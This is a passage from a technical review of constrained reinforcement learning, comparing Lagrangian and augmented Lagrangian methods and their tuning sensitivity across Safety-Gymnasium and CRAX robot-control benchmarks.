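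Ding and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft and ran it on a real arm. The constraint required the contact force to stay at or below 15 newtons in more than 99.8% of steps. In 20 trials the arm succeeded 80% of the time, against 30% for ordinary PPO. The average peak force in successful trials fell from 53 newtons to 29, and to 22 with the extra term. These peaks are still above 15 newtons, which the constraint permits because it limits how often the force exceeds that level, not how high it gets. Since ordinary PPO has no constraint, this comparison supports using one but provides little evidence about the quadratic term.

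### A multiplier for every state

A single λ applies the same penalty to risk in every state, although a robot beside a hazard needs a stronger deterrent than one in the open. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the ADRC multiplier) therefore gives each state its own limit and multiplier. It limits F(x), the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state x onwards, to 0.1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, one certain violation is acceptable only if it is about 230 or more steps away.

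Continuous tasks have infinitely many states, so a neural network has to supply the multiplier for each state. An earlier method trained such a network by gradient ascent on the violation, which led to large oscillations. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for them. Because the network generalises, raising the multiplier inside a hazard can also raise it in safe places nearby. And once the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, training the network on other regions can erase the penalty there.

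Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty to SAC state by state and changes how the multiplier network learns. For each state in a sample, it computes the value that the augmented Lagrangian update would give:

target(x) = [λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − 0.1)]₊

It then trains the network to predict these targets by ordinary regression, taking five small gradient steps after every 200 policy updates. Wherever the target is positive, the first step has the same direction as gradient ascent. Any difference from gradient ascent must come from the later steps, if the targets stay fixed while the network approaches them, and from the floor at zero, which keeps the multipliers from falling indefinitely in safe states.

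The penalty weight ρ follows a version of APPO's rule. It grows by 1% whenever the typical violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a cap of 5. The published list of settings includes the growth rate and the cap but not the starting value of ρ. If ρ started at 1, it would take 162 increases to reach the cap.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that the limiting policies are optimal. The proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex in it, that the algorithm finds the best policy in every round, and that the network reproduces its targets exactly. Deep reinforcement learning does not generally satisfy these conditions.

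The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps on each. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among eight methods. SAC-Lag and the earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly. An adaptation of APPO to SAC and a PID multiplier both oscillated less, but often had lower returns. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but went back to gradient ascent for the multiplier network, the oscillations increased again, so the penalty alone was not enough to stabilise the network.

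Maps of the learned multipliers are also physically plausible. As the robot's speed rises, the multiplier falls inside a hazard, because the robot will leave it sooner, and rises around the hazard, because the robot needs more room to brake.

### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in small steps. Unlike the bell-shaped action distributions discussed earlier, it can pass a hazard on the left or right without favouring the middle. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, train such a policy under a cost limit.

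In their set-up each refinement moves the action towards lower "energy", a score that is low for good actions. The obvious choice of energy is the Lagrangian of a single action,

−Q(s, a) + λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)

where Q and Q_c are the critics' predictions of return and cost after taking action a in state s. Cheng and colleagues found that this choice made training unstable. Early in training the critics are inaccurate, so the energy is irregular, and each movement of λ reshapes it. Their algorithm, ALGD, uses the augmented Lagrangian of the action instead, which adds curvature near the limit in the directions that change the predicted cost. It also averages several cost critics, and it estimates the direction of each refinement from a sample of nearby actions, with more weight on those of lower energy.

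ALGD squares the predicted violation of each action, while APPO and PPO-EAL square the average violation. ALGD therefore penalises some policies that meet the limit on average, such as one that is very safe in most states and risky in a few. Cheng and colleagues state that adding the squared term does not change the optimal policy distribution once λ has its optimal value. But by their formula, the energies with and without this term differ by (ρ/2)(Q_c − d)² wherever the penalty is active. The two distributions therefore match only if that difference is the same for every action the policy might take, which is generally not the case.

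In practice the change helped. When they trained the same kind of diffusion policy with each energy, λ oscillated under the plain Lagrangian and settled under the augmented one, and the cost fell to the limit much sooner. Across tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and a set of speed-limited robots, ALGD met every limit with competitive returns. Cheng and colleagues also added an augmented Lagrangian to ordinary SAC and saw no consistent improvement, which they attribute to SAC's bell-shaped action distribution. Together with the weak results for APPO on SAC in the tests of SAC-ALaM, this suggests that the benefit of the quadratic term depends on the algorithm around it. (Their baselines also included CAL, another off-policy augmented Lagrangian method, which a later section covers.)

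### Scaling the penalty by the cost gradient

None of these penalty weights takes account of how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy's parameters. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, build this in. Suppose a policy is 10 units over the limit, and let ∇g be the gradient of the violation with respect to the parameters. If the cost changed in a straight line, the shortest step back to the limit would have length

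g / ‖∇g‖

With a gradient of length 2, the policy has to move a distance of 5. With a gradient of length 20, a distance of 0.5 is enough, and a longer step would take the cost well below the limit. CSPO therefore divides the quadratic penalty by the squared length of the gradient:

(α/2) · [g]₊² / ‖∇g‖²

The penalty applies only above the limit. Its weight ρ is in effect α/‖∇g‖², where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty's strength. At α = 0.3, ρ is 0.075 for a gradient of length 2 and 0.00075 for one of length 20. CSPO recomputes ρ once per batch, which takes one extra gradient calculation, and updates the multiplier by ordinary dual ascent.

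This scaling removes one of the dependences on units that earlier sections described. Measuring cost in units ten times smaller makes both g and its gradient ten times larger, so the penalty stays the same. The reward scale still matters unless the code standardises the advantages, because doubling every reward doubles the reward gradient but leaves the penalty unchanged. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small policy step is guaranteed to reduce the violation only when g is above roughly δ/α. Because δ is the product of bounds on the reward and cost gradients, this threshold grows with the reward scale.

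They present α as the fraction of the violation that a correction removes, which would be true for a gradient step of size 1. At the learning rate in their experiments, 0.0003, the penalty with α = 0.85 would remove about 0.03% of the violation per plain gradient step. Their training takes many steps per batch and can use Adam, which rescales them, so α is better understood as the penalty's relative strength.

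Measured gradients are noisy, so the practical version limits the weight to a fixed range and smooths it over time. These safeguards add four settings: two bounds, a smoothing rate and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

### Final costs in the CSPO comparison

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods, including APPO, PPO-Lag and a PID multiplier, on five velocity tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They ran each method five times per task, for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. For the last 100 of 500 epochs, they report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the data. APPO used a penalty weight of 0.2 on every task, while CSPO used α = 0.85 for the velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

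The table gives the return on eight of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,093 (25.3) | 6,415 (25.5) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,771 (23.1) | 1,841 (24.6) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 1,230 (23.6) | 607 (22.6) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 75 (2.6) | 64 (30.5) |
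| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.7 (26.8) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.0 (25.2) | 9.1 (24.1) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 23.1 (24.3) | 21.8 (22.0) |

On the ninth task, CarButton, CSPO had a return of 0.70 at a cost of 23.4, and PPO-Lag had 0.52 at 25.8.

CSPO's average cost was under the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lag's average cost was over the limit on four, by less than 2 units on three of them and by 5.5 on Swimmer. APPO exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks in the table, by 0.3 at most. So the quadratic term brought the final cost closer to the limit in some cases, but APPO's return was higher than PPO-Lag's on only three of the eight tasks.

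On half-cheetah, the PID multiplier had a higher return than CSPO, reaching 2,798 at a cost of 24.2. But it did badly on navigation, with a return of 6.4 on PointGoal.

The weakest part of this comparison is its baseline. The PPO-Lag runs by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, used three of the same velocity tasks with the same limit, number of steps and number of runs. Their returns match CSPO's on ant and hopper and exceed CSPO's by half on half-cheetah, with average costs under the limit. The two groups averaged their results differently, but that can hardly explain why PPO-Lag's return on hopper was 607 in one study and 1,675 in the other. On hopper, differences in implementation and settings evidently matter more than the choice between a plain and an augmented Lagrangian.

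Belouadah and colleagues point out that CSPO becomes PPO-Lag at α = 0 and resembles APPO without the gradient scaling, and they conclude that CSPO outperforms both because of the scaling. But APPO also differs from CSPO in where its penalty starts, how it updates λ, and its penalty weight. Running CSPO with the scaling switched off would be a cleaner test.

### Shorter violations, but more of them

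Belouadah and colleagues also measured how the methods behave after they break the limit. They report the number of violations and the time to safety, which is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. Each counted violation must be a single epoch over the limit, because PPO-Lag has 122 violations and a time to safety of 14 epochs for ant, and 122 separate violations of that length cannot fit into 500 epochs.

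| Task | Time to safety: PPO-Lag | APPO | CSPO | Epochs over the limit: PPO-Lag | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 112 | 116 | 66 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 83 | 145 | 104 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 141 | 135 | 117 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 214 | 142 | 116 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 122 | 139 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 140 | 135 | 101 |
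| Half-cheetah | 26.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 110 | 84 | 40 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 83 | 129 | 13 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

APPO returned to safety faster than PPO-Lag on eight of the nine tasks, and by a wide margin on several, but it spent fewer epochs over the limit on only five. Dividing the epochs over the limit by the time to safety gives a rough number of separate violations. By this estimate, APPO broke the limit more often than PPO-Lag on every task. On hopper, PPO-Lag had about 4 violations and APPO about 44, and on PointGoal they had about 16 and 28.

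Noise explains much of this pattern. PPO-Lag tends to make long swings, with many epochs above the limit followed by many below. A method that holds the cost tightly at the limit removes the swings, but about half of all epochs still exceed the limit by chance. If each epoch's noise is independent, these violations last two epochs on average. Damping therefore cannot reduce the share of epochs over the limit much below half unless the agent also aims for a cost below the limit. The counts also leave out the size of each violation. Many violations of 1 unit may do less harm than a few of 30, and the table doesn't show which method incurred more excess cost.

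CSPO had fewer epochs over the limit than APPO on every task, and fewer than PPO-Lag on seven. This is partly because CSPO was cautious, with a final cost of only 7.1 on hopper and 15.5 on half-cheetah. Belouadah and colleagues examined how CSPO's recovery time varied with the length of the cost gradient on the three tasks where APPO recovered faster. On humanoid, CSPO recovered in 2.3 epochs when the gradient was short and 6.2 when it was long, as expected from a penalty that weakens when the cost is very sensitive to the policy.

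### Where the tuning goes

The best evidence that an augmented Lagrangian can make tuning easier comes from Belouadah and colleagues, who trained CSPO and PPO-Lag with four starting values of the multiplier λ and four learning rates for it. CSPO's final return and cost were similar for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05. At 0.1, it was too cautious, with lower returns and part of the cost allowance unused for the rest of training. PPO-Lag was more sensitive to the starting value. High values often made it overly cautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillation. Changing the learning rate mainly affected CSPO early in training, whereas it changed the size of PPO-Lag's oscillations. CSPO's quadratic penalty responds to a violation immediately, so CSPO depends less on how quickly λ adjusts.

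That test did not vary α, the setting that CSPO adds. On PointGoal, a larger α brought the cost under the limit sooner but temporarily reduced the return. Belouadah and colleagues recommend a large α where violations are likely to be sudden and large, and a small one where they build up gradually. A designer has to know the task to follow this advice. They also offer a rule that sets α automatically to the violation divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2 and a cost of 50 gives α = 1. The rule controlled costs about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently improve the return over a well-tuned one. It removes a choice that varies from task to task, but the main results do not use it.

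The other algorithms make a similar exchange.

| Algorithm | What it squares | How it sets the penalty weight | Tests of other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | average violation, starting below the limit | grows by a constant factor, without a cap | yes; reported as stable over a wide range |
| PPO-EAL | average violation above the limit | constant, equal to the multiplier's step size | up to 100 times the default; fails at 50 and 100 |
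| SAC-ALaM | predicted violation in each state, starting below the limit | grows by 1% at a time, up to 5 | none reported |
| ALGD | predicted violation of each action, starting below the limit | the designer chooses it | yes; reported as not needing careful tuning |
| CSPO | average violation above the limit | α divided by the squared gradient length | several values of α on PointGoal, and an automatic rule |

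APPO uses ρ as the multiplier's step size, so it has no separate η, but it needs a starting ρ and a growth factor. PPO-EAL ties ρ to η, which avoids one new setting, but its extra term adds another. SAC-ALaM needs a cap, a growth rate and a schedule for the multiplier network. CSPO keeps the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, and adds α and the safeguards around the gradient. None of the five removes the need for tuning, and most have more settings than PPO-Lag.

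Replacing the old settings with new ones can still be worthwhile if the new ones need less precise tuning, as ρ does in the toy problem. There is less evidence of this for neural policies. The CSPO test compares the two kinds of method only on the multiplier's settings, which favors a method that has a second way to push the cost down. A fairer test would vary α or ρ as widely as η, run on tasks that nobody had used to choose the defaults, and give PPO-Lag the same number of tuning runs.

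## What happens when the settings are varied

Several studies come close to that fairer test by changing one setting at a time. Spoor and colleagues varied the multiplier λ itself, while Tomilin and colleagues varied how fast λ adapts, along with PPO's ordinary settings. Much of the apparent disagreement about tuning comes from this difference in which settings were varied.

### Twenty-five fixed multipliers

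In a study from October 2025, revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. In four tasks the Point robot circles inside a boundary, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four a simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant runs under a speed limit. Each run lasted 35 million steps, with ten seeds per value. The study had 2,480 runs in total, including those with the learned multipliers described below.

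Each value of λ gives one point, the average return and cost over the last 5% of training. The 25 points, smoothed, trace an estimate of the return-cost frontier. Its shape differed between tasks:

- On the circle task it is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond, so a limit of 10 is restrictive and a limit of 100 hardly matters.
- On the button task the slope is roughly constant.
- For the hopper it is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

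In theory, the frontier over all possible policies is concave, so its slope cannot increase as the cost rises. The slope does increase in the last stretch of the hopper's frontier, which must be due to the limits of the network, imperfect training or the large noise between seeds. In a smaller test on the circle task, SAC's frontier had a worse trade-off than PPO's, so these curves depend on the algorithm as well as the task.

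The best λ is the one at which the cost curve crosses the limit.

| Task | Limits | Best λ, tighter limit | Best λ, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 10 and 25 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Point, goal | 10 and 25 | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Point, button | 10 and 25 | 7.95 | 4.33 |
| Point, push | 10 and 25 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker | 25 and 400 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 and 400 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
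| Ant | 25 and 400 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

At a limit of 25, the best value of λ varies sixfold between tasks. The hopper's best value, 0.07, is an extrapolation, since the lowest value in the sweep was 0.1. Spoor and colleagues conclude that performance is highly sensitive to λ and that no value carries over from one task or limit to another.

Their set-up probably exaggerates this sensitivity. In every run they rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which Stooke and colleagues had proposed as a fix for differences in units. In the toy problem, the return pushes the cost up with a force of 5/√c and the rescaled penalty pushes it down with a force of λ × 5/√c, so the two balance only at λ = 1, whatever the cost. At λ = 0.9 the cost rises to its maximum of 100, and at λ = 1.1 it falls to zero, so no fixed multiplier reliably stops it at 25. Noise in real gradients blurs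 this effect, which is presumably why the sweep found intermediate costs. Even so, six of the eight best multipliers at a limit of 25 lie between 0.7 and 1.7. A learned multiplier works better with the rescaling because it falls again once the cost is below the limit.

### Fixed and learned multipliers at two limits

Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with two learned ones, at both limits. One learned multiplier was updated by dual ascent with a step size of 0.035 and the other by PID control, and both started at 1. The table gives the average return, with the cost in brackets.

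| Task and limit | Best fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Button, 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
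| Push, 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker, 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
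| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

No method was best in every case. Among the methods that kept average cost within the limit, dual ascent had the highest return in seven of the sixteen cases, PID in six and the fixed value in two. In the remaining case, the goal task at a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, two of them by only about 2%.

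The "best" fixed value was a poor benchmark. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, it left at least three quarters of the allowed cost unused. For the ant, the return varied so much between seeds (standard deviation 6,697) that the average was negative. Spoor and colleagues attribute some deviations of this kind to how they smoothed their curves.

Runs with the PID multiplier exceeded the limit in seven cases, but this is weak evidence against PID control because only one setting was tested, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. On the goal task with a limit of 10, the PID runs finished 17 units over the limit. The multiplier needed there, based on the fixed-λ curve, was 4.67. At the K_I tested, an excess of 17 units in every one of the 1,750 updates would add only about 3 to λ. The proportional term adds only 0.002 for an excess of that size, so the comparison is in effect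 between a fast integral controller and a very slow one. Stooke and colleagues had used much larger proportional gains, of 0.25 and 1.

Dual ascent exceeded the limit in four cases, and never by more than 2.8 units on average. Spoor and colleagues did not vary the step size or starting value of dual ascent. Their evidence of high sensitivity therefore concerns a fixed multiplier, and dual ascent is meant to remove that sensitivity.

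They recommend testing each task at two or three limits, taken from steep and flat parts of its frontier, such as 15 and 40 for the goal task. None of the limits they recommend for any task is the usual 25.

### Costs and returns in CRAX

CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, provides the strongest evidence that costs do not depend on careful tuning. Three of its eight tasks are versions of the Point robot's goal, push and circle tasks. The other five are a humanoid under a speed limit, a humanoid under a low ceiling, a walker on a path with hazards, a six-legged spider that must keep some feet off the ground, and a two-jointed arm that reaches for targets. Each task has three difficulty levels, making 24 combinations. Every run lasted 500 million steps, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25.

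A method counts as safe on a combination if its average cost is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest return among the safe methods.

| Method | How it handles the cost | Safe, of 24 | Wins, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | learned multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | learned multiplier, with policy updates kept close to the old policy | 20 | 6 |
| PPO with PID | PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty weight that grows while the cost is over the limit | 17 | 8 |
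| CRPO | improves the return when under the limit, cuts the cost when over it | 14 | 3 |
| PPOCost | fixed fine of 1 per unit of cost | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | gives the policy its remaining cost allowance as an input | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | ignores the cost | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lag failed only once, with a cost of 25.3. The PID multiplier failed five times, but never by more than 1.5 units, so the strict threshold makes it look much worse than it was. The fixed penalty was safe on only half of the combinations, as one would expect when nobody has tuned its weight to the task.

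PPO-Lag often paid for its safety with a low return. On the second level of the goal task it had a return of 16.7, while FOCOPS reached 73.3 within the same limit. On the hardest spider level its cost was 1.4 and its return was zero, so the spider was safe because it barely walked. (No method that stayed within the limit had a return above 0.1 on that level.)

Some of this caution looks like a side effect of how CRAX measures violations. On the easiest low-ceiling level, PPO without any constraint had a return of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2, already under the limit of 25. λ should therefore stay at its starting value of zero, and PPO-Lag should match PPO. Instead, PPO-Lag had a return of 2,793 and a cost of 6.4. This is probably because CRAX updates λ using the cost per step, and divides the limit by the maximum episode length of 1,000 steps, which gives 0.025 per step. A humanoid that falls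 after 200 steps with a total cost of 8 is well under the limit for the episode, but its cost per step is 0.04, so λ rises. The results across tasks fit this explanation. On the four walking and running tasks, where a fall can end an episode early, PPO-Lag's cost never exceeded 20. On the other four, it was above 23 in eight of twelve combinations.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each of them on every task. Tightening the limit by 10 lowered the return by more than loosening it by 10 raised it. The same happens in the toy problem, where tightening the limit lowers the return by 11.3 and loosening it raises the return by 9.2.

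Other changes to the set-up did affect safety. When agents learned from camera images on the three Point tasks, returns fell and the constrained methods no longer reliably stayed within the limit. When training started from a policy trained without any constraint, every method except FOCOPS ended over the limit on the hardest version of the reaching task. SAC-Lag stayed within the limit on all four tasks where Tomilin and colleagues tried it, but its costs of 5.4 on the goal task and 0.4 on an ant-running task left most of the allowance unused.

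### Which settings moved the return

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time on the easiest level of three tasks (goal, push and reaching), with three seeds for each value. The table gives PPO-Lag's return on each task, with the cost in brackets. The entropy bonus rewards randomness in the policy. The last row gives the results for the unchanged settings, using the ten seeds from the main comparison.

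| Change | Steps | Goal | Push | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 million | 33.9 (23.8) | 25.3 (24.6) | 38.0 (25.6) |
| PPO clip from 0.3 to 0.1 | 300 million | 37.2 (24.9) | 81.2 (24.9) | 108.7 (24.3) |
| Entropy bonus from 0.005 to 0.02 | 300 million | 36.4 (24.9) | 70.1 (25.0) | 117.3 (24.3) |
| No entropy bonus | 300 million | 31.8 (23.3) | 4.7 (24.6) | 11.8 (32.0) |
| Policy learning rate doubled | 300 million | 34.9 (24.8) | 51.4 (25.1) | 82.3 (24.4) |
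| None | 500 million | 34.5 (24.5) | 32.1 (25.2) | 56.8 (24.0) |
| Multiplier step from 3 to 10 | 500 million | 34.4 (24.9) | 39.4 (25.1) | 50.7 (22.3) |
| Multiplier step from 3 to 30 | 500 million | 34.1 (25.0) | 23.7 (24.9) | 40.6 (28.3) |
| None, ten seeds | 500 million | 34.3 (24.9) | 26.6 (17.6) | 100.2 (23.9) |

The cost stayed close to 25 in most rows, while the return on the push task ranged from 4.7 to 81.2. The PPO clip, which is not a safety setting, had the largest effect on that return. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the push return of PPO-Lag, and also raised the PID version's from 31 to 81 and P3O's from 34 to 82. All three then outscored FOCOPS, which had scored 50 in the same sweep. The main comparison used a clip of 0.3 for every run, so PPO-Lag's low number of wins may be due as much to that choice as to the Lagrangian method.

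The PID gains had little effect on cost, except that lowering K_P from 10 to 1 resulted in a cost of 28.3 on the goal task. Varying K_I a hundredfold changed the average cost by less than 1 unit on every task. PPOSauté, which has no multiplier, was far more sensitive to its settings. Its costs ranged from 84 to 102 when the discount on its cost allowance was 0.95, but at 0.999 it earned almost no reward on two of the three tasks.

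Three seeds are too few to show whether the multiplier's step size affects the return. On the reaching task, the unchanged settings gave 56.8 with three seeds and 100.2 with ten, a gap larger than any difference between the three step sizes. Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of using few seeds by training every method with 20. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and 22% with five. On the push and reaching tasks, two of the three in the sweep, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower than with 20 seeds. The effect of the PPO clip is too large and too consistent across methods to be explained by the small number of seeds, but a moderate effect of the multiplier's step size could easily have gone unnoticed.

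### Reports of high and low sensitivity

Warnings about the multiplier's learning rate predate both studies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a third group of that name, tested off-policy methods on safe driving in *SafeRL-Kit*. A simulated racing car incurred a cost for each step above 1.5 metres per second, and a more realistic car incurred one for each step in which it hit something or left the road. They found that the Lagrangian methods made λ oscillate, and that raising its learning rate could degrade performance dramatically. They advise making that rate much smaller than the policy's, and used 0.00001 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy.

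The effect was strongest for a method that trains a neural network to supply a multiplier for each state. SAC-ALaM later tried to stabilise this kind of network. The evidence is narrow because the researchers varied the rate on only one task for each of two methods. They were also proposing a competing method with a fixed penalty weight. They report that its results hardly changed once the weight was large enough, but they still suggest a grid search to find a good weight.

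Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, extended the comparison to six tasks but based their warning on the same pair of tests. They wanted a policy with no unsafe steps, so they capped the expected discounted cost at 0.1. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, only 0.03% of steps were unsafe on a pole-balancing task, but a speed-limited ant broke its limit in 27% of steps. A limit near zero is hard to enforce with any multiplier. In the toy problem, a limit of 0.1 needs a λ of about 16, compared with 1 for a limit of 25. In a separate pole-balancing test with a limit of zero, PPO-Lag failed to improve its policy and still incurred costs.

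By contrast, FOCOPS seems to depend little on its multiplier's settings. Its developers reported in 2020 that removing the cap on the multiplier lowered performance by only 0.3% on average, while changing the weight that keeps the new policy close to the old one lowered it by 7.4%. Neither test varied the multiplier's step size. When Tomilin and colleagues later varied it tenfold, the cost stayed between 24.1 and 25.4 on all three tasks, and the return changed by less than 10%.

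In November 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* added a sweep of the cost limit against the multiplier's step size for a Lagrangian version of PPO. The agent crosses a simulated city by choosing which way to drive to the next intersection, and the episode ends if it enters an unsafe cell. Even after this tuning, the Lagrangian agent had many more violations during training than an agent with a learned shield, which reduces the probability of choosing options that the shield predicts are unsafe. On the larger map, the shielded agent had 87% fewer violations than PPO without a constraint and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian agent. These figures imply that the Lagrangian penalty removed only about a quarter of the violations. On the smaller map, the Lagrangian agent learned a nearly optimal policy. An agent that drives into a pedestrian there earns nothing, so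 the final policy must have been mostly safe and the violations must have come earlier in training.

Tuning the limit also changes its meaning. If a designer sets a limit of 5 to get the violation rate they wanted from a limit of 10, they are again searching for a number by trial and error, which the constraint was supposed to avoid.

### Why the cost varies so little

The arithmetic of dual ascent explains much of the CRAX result. Adding up the update rule over N updates gives

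average violation ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (η·N)

The two sides are equal if λ never reaches its lower limit of zero. If λ settles at a moderate value and η·N is large, the average excess during training must therefore be small, regardless of how well the policy is learning.

In CRAX, a step size of 3 on the cost per step corresponds to 0.003 on the cost of a 1,000-step episode. By the conventions of Brax, the library on which its PPO code is based, each batch holds about 262,000 steps, so a full run has about 1,900 batches. If λ is updated once per batch, η·N is about 5.7, and each unit by which λ rises allows an average excess of at most 0.18. The other step sizes in the sweep, 10 and 30, lower this bound further, and Tomilin and colleagues tried no value below 3. With a step size of 0.03, the same formula would allow an average excess of 17.5 for each unit of λ, so the cost could stay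 far over the limit for the whole run, as it did with the slow PID multiplier in the study by Spoor and colleagues. Stooke and colleagues saw large swings at their lowest values of K_I, so the conclusion of a sweep can depend on the range it covers.

The formula does not limit the swings around the average, and it does not include the return. In the toy problem with η = 0.05, the swings never die out and lower the return, yet the average cost is exactly 25. This setting would count as robust in a study based on average cost, but not in one based on the return or on individual policies.

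Averaging over seeds can hide swings in the same way, because different runs are at different points of the cycle when training stops. Spoor and colleagues did ten half-cheetah runs with dual ascent. The average cost was 22.3, below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation between seeds was 15.1, so some of the runs were almost certainly well over the limit.

Final costs also do not show how far a method exceeded the limit earlier in training. On the easiest level of each CRAX task, Tomilin and colleagues measured the average excess over the limit during training. On the speed-limited humanoid, PPO-Lag, its PID version and P3O all exceeded the limit earlier in training but ended within it, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit. The PID version had a smaller average excess than PPO-Lag on every task where either broke the limit, although their final costs were similar.

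### Other differences between the studies

Training length matters in some cases. With the same settings, P3O's cost on the CRAX reaching task was 32.2 after 300 million steps and 25.4 after 500 million, though both figures come from three seeds. The 2022 driving study trained for at most 1 million steps, which leaves little time for λ to recover from a bad start. But short training does not always cause a problem. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lag on the ant-running task for only 2 million steps in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. The cost ended up oscillating around the limit of 25 in both, with less overshoot in CRAX. This also suggests that the new simulator is not the main reason for the difference, at least on that task.

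Parallel simulation gives each CRAX update 262,000 steps, or about 260 full episodes, compared with 20 in the usual OmniSafe settings. In the earlier example of a noisy cost, this would cut the standard error from about 4.5 to about 1.2. A less noisy estimate of the violation should make both λ and the policy steadier. None of these studies varied the batch size on its own, so the size of this effect is unknown.

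The scaling of costs and gradients is another plausible cause. CRAX standardises the advantages and measures cost per step, and Spoor and colleagues balance the two gradients. Both choices reduce the effect of a task's units, so a default step size is more likely to work on a new task. The driving study used neither, and its policy gradient grows with λ because it is not divided by 1 + λ. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, blame this growth for the instability of Lagrangian methods in general. They assume a penalty that can only push λ upwards, whereas in PPO-Lag λ falls again when the cost is under the limit. Adam would also offset much of the gradient's growth by rescaling the policy's steps.

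The driving study's off-policy method also updates λ alongside the policy, hundreds of thousands of times in a run, while PPO-Lag updates it once per batch. A learning rate of 0.035 is workable for PPO-Lag, but in the off-policy method it would let λ move thousands of times further between comparable changes in the policy. A warning about step sizes in one algorithm therefore does not directly apply to the other.

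The multiplier's starting value remains almost untested. Every PPO-Lag run in CRAX started with λ at 0, and both learned multipliers in the study by Spoor and colleagues started at 1. Belouadah and colleagues found PPO-Lag sensitive to the starting value, though in runs of only 500 updates. By the formula above, a poor starting value should matter less with more updates, but nobody has yet repeated their test on runs as long as those in CRAX.

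## Whether costs stay under the limit across environments

Designers often start a new task with somebody else's settings, so it matters how well these methods work when the same settings are used across many environments. The most favourable test of this is CRAX, where PPO-Lag stayed under the limit on 23 of 24 combinations. Results from the other tests are less consistent.
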